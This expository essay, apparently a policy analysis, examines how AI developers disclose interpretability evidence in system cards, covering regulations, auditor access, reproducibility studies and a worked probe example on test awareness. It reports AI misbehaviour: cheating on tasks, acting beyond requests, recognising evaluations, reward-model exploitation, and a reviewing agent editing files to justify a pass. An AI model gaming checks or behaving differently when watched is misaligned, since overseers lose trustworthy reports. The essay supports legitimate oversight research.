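The cards contain enough detail to criticise the methods but not enough to repeat the analyses. For Mythos Preview and Opus 5, an outside researcher lacks:

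- **The model:** the weights and activations are private, so nobody outside can rerun a transcript or steer a feature.
- **The features:** Anthropic prints examples for selected features, but not the full list it monitored or the candidates it rejected.
- **The prompts:** a few sample sentences stand in for the sets of pairs behind the probe and the steering vectors.
- **The thresholds:** the 99th percentile refers to an unpublished calibration set, and language models with unpublished instructions made many of the classifications.
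- **The denominators:** the cards don't report how many transcripts the feature monitoring or the investigator covered, or how many findings people threw out.

Outsiders can test the verbaliser as a method, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and trained versions for popular open models. They also report that auditing agents that used the verbaliser beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Such tests can establish how often the verbaliser's descriptions are wrong in general, but not whether a particular sentence about Claude is right.

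Anthropic publishes some of its failed analyses. Besides the noisy probe and the missing grader feature, the Mythos Preview card describes an attempt to explain why post-training had increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked. The researchers couldn't trace the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. Searching the training data for telling phrases worked better in some cases, and turned up examples that had rewarded closely related behaviour. Reporting these failures makes the card more credible, but readers still can't tell how many others went unreported.

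### What outside reviewers examined

Outside organisations tested several of these models before release, mostly through their outputs. The UK government's AI Security Institute received a pre-release version of Opus 5 and could read its full written reasoning. Anthropic reproduces the institute's findings word for word in the Opus 5 card, and they concern the model's behaviour. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs where the institute hadn't raised the subject. When asked to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, so what a model mentions is a poor guide to what it can detect.

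The institute also acknowledges that models may recognise they are being tested and act on this without saying so, and it says it can't be confident that good results would carry over to deployment. Internal evidence could help with this problem, but the institute describes only behavioural tests.

METR, which evaluates advanced models, looked mainly at whether these models could speed up AI research. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that it did not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. It had ten business days of API access. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also received visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. The reviews of Mythos 5 by METR (2026) and of Mythos 5.2 by METR (2026) also concentrated on capabilities. METR drafted its summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos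 5.2, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the text. A system card's statement about consistent external testing may be accurate but irrelevant to claims about the model's internals.

METR (2026) came closer to such claims in an earlier review. In March 2026, it assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, using an unredacted version. Reviewers with that access can criticise the argument about alignment itself, but they would also need the activations, or at least the complete results of the analyses, to check the internal evidence.

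OpenAI gave METR a different set of materials for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to METR (2026), they included the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published review. A chain of thought is text that the model writes before it answers. It can reveal reasoning that the final answer leaves out, but it is still output, not a measurement of activations. METR's list doesn't mention access to activations, but it covers only what one reviewer received, so it is not enough to show whether OpenAI or Google publishes less internal evidence with its models than Anthropic does.

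## What developers should disclose when they release a model

Developers can currently choose whether to publish evidence from a model's activations. Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53 requires them to publish it, and New York's RAISE Act probably won't either. These rules cover risks, tests and safeguards, and a developer can comply with them without looking inside the model.

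### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, whose most relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but, according to the National Law Review, did not change the timetable for these duties.

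Under the code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and specify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, describe how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office sees the full text, except what national security law requires the developer to remove. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

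The code mentions activations only as something evaluators should be able to access "as appropriate". A finding about a model's internals could still fall under the reporting duty, because the code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk and defines evaluation broadly as a technique for assessing risk. A developer that used activations to measure this ability for its risk assessment would arguably have to report the result, although one that never made the measurement would have nothing to report.

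California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires every developer of such a model to publish a transparency report on release, with basic facts such as supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One listed cause is a model that evades its developer's control.

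SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A misleading claim about a model's internals could therefore break the law if it concerned such a risk, even though developers don't have to make any claims about internals.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's law, SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Davis Polk, places the heaviest duties on large developers. Its transparency report must include, among other things, the release date, supported languages and types of output, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.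 The act probably does not require internal evidence, mainly because it is similar to SB 53. But the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department could later require more detailed reporting.

SB 53 lets developers put the required information in a system card or model card. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limitations. This format suits claims about outputs, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the tests. Readers have only the document to judge a claim about a private model's activations, so it needs to include much more detail about how the researchers reached the result.

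In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, argues that a system card should report an evaluation for every behaviour in the developer's published specification, or explain why there is none. The same rule would work for analyses of a model's internals. Readers could then tell whether a card reports no finding on a subject because the analysis found nothing, because it failed, or because nobody tried it.

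### Would two analysts report the same thing?

The AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations for high-risk systems, a separate category that includes AI used in employment and credit assessment. Providers of these systems will have to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used the name-completion task in GPT-2 small to examine whether circuits could supply such documentation. Mahale reasoned that the documentation is useful only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and tool, would produce a compatible account.

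Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, including the search method, the type of ablation, the metric and the rule for setting the circuit's size. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, for example that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers. The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations of settings give different statements:

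F = 1 − [ sum over statements of n(n − 1) ] / [ N(N − 1) ]

Here n is the number of combinations that give a particular statement, and N is the total number of combinations. Suppose ten analysts each use a different combination, and five conclude that early layers matter most, three say late layers and two say middle layers. The flip rate is then 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) / 90, or 69%.

In the experiment, 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations that ran produced a statement. The flip rate, the share of pairs that disagreed, was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of combinations, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large enough share of combinations support it, but no statement met even the most lenient of the three thresholds, 80%. Holding the metric constant lowered the flip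 rate only to 59.4%, although the metric was the most influential choice. When Mahale left circuit size out of the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

The flip rate probably overstates how often real analysts would disagree, because it gives every combination equal weight and analysts are likely to favour a few popular ones. More than half of the combinations also dropped out because no circuit met their threshold, which left one metric with 52% of the remaining sample instead of 25%. The study covers only one small model and one task. But the disagreement between early and late layers is a contradiction, so a developer who publishes a circuit without its settings leaves out information that could reverse the conclusion.

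### Proposals from researchers

Besides the settings, readers need to know the identification assumptions that a causal claim depends on, which papers often leave unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found none with a section dedicated to these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four didn't state them at all. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom reveal one. The finding therefore rests mostly on the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu selected by hand and one person coded.

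Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in a paper's abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers would list each assumption, the evidence for it, and either a test of it or a description of what result would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. One assumption of activation patching is that inserting an activation doesn't switch on a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the supposedly correct direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but patching a direction at right angles to it produced the same change.

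The presence of an assumptions section is a poor measure of whether researchers took an assumption seriously. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways in their name circuit, yet Wang and colleagues reported backup heads and poor completeness results. Researchers could also paste in a standard list of assumptions and test none of them. Lin and Liu recognise this risk and want reviewers to check that stated assumptions come with real tests.

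Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Only the first would show that the model infers gender from a job. To find out which it is, a researcher needs sentences about a doctor who isn't male or a male who isn't a doctor, such as a male nurse. A good claim would let researchers predict what the neuron does on those sentences, and others who repeated the test would get the same result.

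These standards are useful, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Even when a prediction is correct, the details of the explanation can remain unconfirmed, as in the test that repeated both names in GPT-2's prompts.

A reader can't judge reproducibility from a paper's text alone. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, therefore built an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by running its code. The agent answers yes-or-no questions about whether the claims fit the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they extend to new models or data. They tested it on 30 projects, ten by human researchers and twenty by AI agents. The reviewing agent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of judgements, and it caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and another 51 that they had missed. When it couldn't run code, agreement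 fell to about 45%.

Some of the errors were serious. In one project on name completion, an AI researcher concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another, the code calculated a score from only the first 20 examples, which the write-up didn't mention. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full dataset, so the shortcut had not inflated the result, but readers couldn't have known that.

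The reviewing agent also makes mistakes. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it missed 20 problems that people found. The human reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one human reviewer. For a system card, only the developer or a reviewer with special access could rerun the analysis.

All these checks happen around publication, but evidence often changes later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later showed that both were partly correct but that their methods made the two studies impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. The platform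 would also record which claims depend on which others. Over time, the community would turn good practice into guidelines for auditors.

If a type of probe failed on open models, researchers could use such records to find every system card that relied on it. But the plan requires researchers to do work that earns little credit, and they can only discuss what developers publish.

### "The model knew it was being tested"

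Suppose a developer wants to report that a new model "knew" about a test. "Knew" could mean that the model's activations contained information about the test, or that this information changed what the model did. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al., 2026) lists common errors to check for, and the developer's claim risks two of them: inferring causation from a probe alone, and generalising from one set of prompts.

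The disclosure below is for an invented model with invented numbers. The last column gives the source of each requirement. "Inferred" marks requirements based on weaknesses in existing evidence rather than on any of these proposals or laws.

| Item | What the developer discloses | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | In some audits, activations contain information that a probe reads as recognition of a test. The effect of this information on behaviour is a separate, causal claim. | Lin and Liu |
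| Choice of prompts | 1,000 audit conversations, drawn at random from the 12,000 run before release. The developer chose the sampling rule before seeing any results. | Random sampling: Lan and colleagues. Choosing the rule first: inferred |
| Tool and its error | The probe flags 12% of the audits, 5% of 500 genuine conversations with similar requests, and 80% of 200 conversations openly labelled as tests. | Inferred |
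| Other settings tried | With probes at three different layers, the share of audits flagged ranged from 9% to 14%. | Mahale |
| Main assumption | Removing the probe's direction removes recognition of a test and little else. | Lin and Liu |
| Intervention and control | The developer removes the probe's direction and, as a control, makes an equally large change along an unrelated direction. | Interventions and baselines: Lan and colleagues. Equal size: inferred |
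| Rival explanation | The direction may represent general wariness. If so, removing it should have a similar effect in genuine conversations. | A result that would count against the claim: Lin and Liu. This particular rival: inferred |
| Failures | A second probe, trained on different prompts, did no better than chance. | Lan and colleagues |
| Effect on the release decision | The developer gave the audit scores less weight and ran further tests before release. | Reasons for release: the EU code. A link to the internal finding: inferred |
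| Who checked it | An outside evaluator ran the probe on 200 conversations of its own choosing. | Outside involvement: the EU code and SB 53. Rerunning the probe: inferred |

The probe's error rates change the headline figure. If p is the true share of audits in which the model recognised a test, the share that the probe flags should be

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.12

which gives p = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9%. But the 80% comes from conversations openly labelled as tests, where recognition should be easiest to detect. If the probe catches only 40% of cases in which the model works it out for itself, p is 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%. The developer should therefore publish the range and explain why it is wide.

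For the causal claim, the developer measures how often the model complies with a harmful request:

| | Model unchanged | Unrelated direction changed | Probe's direction removed | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 4% | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Genuine conversations | 2% | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

Removing the direction has nearly the same effect in genuine conversations as in audits, so most of the effect seems to come from general wariness. The remaining difference of one point could easily be chance with samples of this size. The comparison isn't perfect, since the model may mistake some genuine conversations for tests. If the developer had reported only the audits, the result would have looked like good evidence that recognising a test makes the model behave better.

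An accurate version of the original sentence would be: "In an estimated 9% to 20% of audits, the model's activations contained information that our probe classifies as recognition of a test. We have not shown that this recognition changed its behaviour." This is less striking, but a regulator can see from it that the effect on behaviour is unknown. The effect might be zero, or several points that the experiment was too small to detect.

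Unresolved uncertainty about test awareness should affect the release decision. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for limitations in the risk assessment, and this uncertainty is a good reason to widen it. Ideally, the developer would also decide beforehand which result would delay the release, and state it in the card. Anthropic didn't do this in the white-box sections of its cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 5.

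### Objections to disclosure

Developers have legitimate trade secrets, and Chan accepts that some of the most informative details, such as how a company generates its training data, may be too sensitive to publish. SB 53 already permits redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, if the developer describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. In the worked example, trade secrecy is a concern mainly for the prompts used to train the probe, because the number of conversations, the error rates and the failed analyses would do little to help a competitor.

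Publishing the probe itself carries more risk. Chan warns that a list of monitoring metrics could help attackers undermine safety filters. Attackers could use a direction in a model's activations directly if the model's weights are public, but they can't do much with it if the model is private, because they can't see the activations.

A developer could also game a probe by training the model until the probe stops flagging anything, whether or not the model has stopped recognising tests. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that two common scores for explanations can likewise be inflated without changing the explanations or the model's predictions. A published card might also end up in a later model's training data and influence its behaviour. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit reward models learned some of its behaviour from documents that only described that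 behaviour.

Developers can reduce these risks by publishing the method and its error rates but sharing the exact probe and a set of test conversations only with auditors. Mueller and colleagues did something similar in their benchmark for circuit-finding methods, which includes a private test. Secrecy makes the probe harder for outsiders to game, but it doesn't stop the developer from training against it, so an auditor would need a separate probe to check for that.

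The amount of work depends on how many findings the disclosure covers. The worked example needs 4,700 runs: three versions each of 1,000 audits and 500 genuine conversations, plus 200 openly labelled tests. A developer can automate most of this, but people would need longer to find suitable genuine conversations and check the scoring. In the study by Bai and colleagues, human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, while the agent took about an hour on projects by human researchers and usually less than half an hour on the others. That much review is practical for a handful of important claims but not for every feature a developer looks at. It would be reasonable to require full disclosure only for findings that the developer uses to argue that its model is safe, and to let it present the rest as leads.

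Automating the review of wording would save time but introduce another source of error. When four language models rated the claims in the audit by Joshi and colleagues, the share rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 51% depending on the model, so a developer free to choose its own automated reviewer could pick a lenient one.

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it might make weak evidence look strong. Lan and colleagues warn of "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist", and propose guidelines as part of a wider discussion, not as a final test. In the worked example, the developer completed every row, but the causal result was still inconclusive. One safeguard would be to show regulators the disclosure and check whether they draw the right conclusion. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) recommends testing explanations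 in their intended setting, with the people who will use them.

Strict standards could also lead developers to publish less. Chan expects that pressure to demonstrate good behaviour could make developers write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve. The incentive to withhold is stronger for internal evidence because nobody has to provide it, so a developer could avoid ten demanding questions about a finding by not publishing it. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring every large developer to list the internal analyses it attempted, or to state that it attempted none.

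### Confidential access for auditors

Some of these problems are easier to solve if an auditor can see what the public can't. The EU code partly provides for this by requiring developers to use independent outside evaluators in most cases and to give them adequate access, including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, so an auditor could use the same private conversations to test several models without the developers training on them.

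With this access, an auditor could run the developer's probe on new conversations, train a second probe, and repeat the interventions with different controls. Mahale's results suggest that the auditor should also choose its settings before seeing the developer's, and then report how much the conclusion depends on the settings. Otherwise the two might agree only because the auditor copied the developer's choices.

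Under the code, a developer can still argue that access to outputs is appropriate and access to activations isn't. Most outside reviewers of recent models have worked mainly from outputs. A developer can also do without an outside evaluator if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Access to activations also creates security risks, which the code requires developers to manage. Regulators need enough skilled staff to use what they receive. When the Commission published the code, the experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

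Confidential access also leaves the public relying on the auditor's word. An auditor could publish a few figures that reveal little confidential information, such as how many conversations it ran, how often the probe flagged genuine ones, and whether the effect on behaviour reappeared. The code lets evaluators control the publication of their findings, within their confidentiality obligations. How developers interpret those obligations matters because a company that can treat an error rate as confidential can keep an unfavourable one out of its system card.
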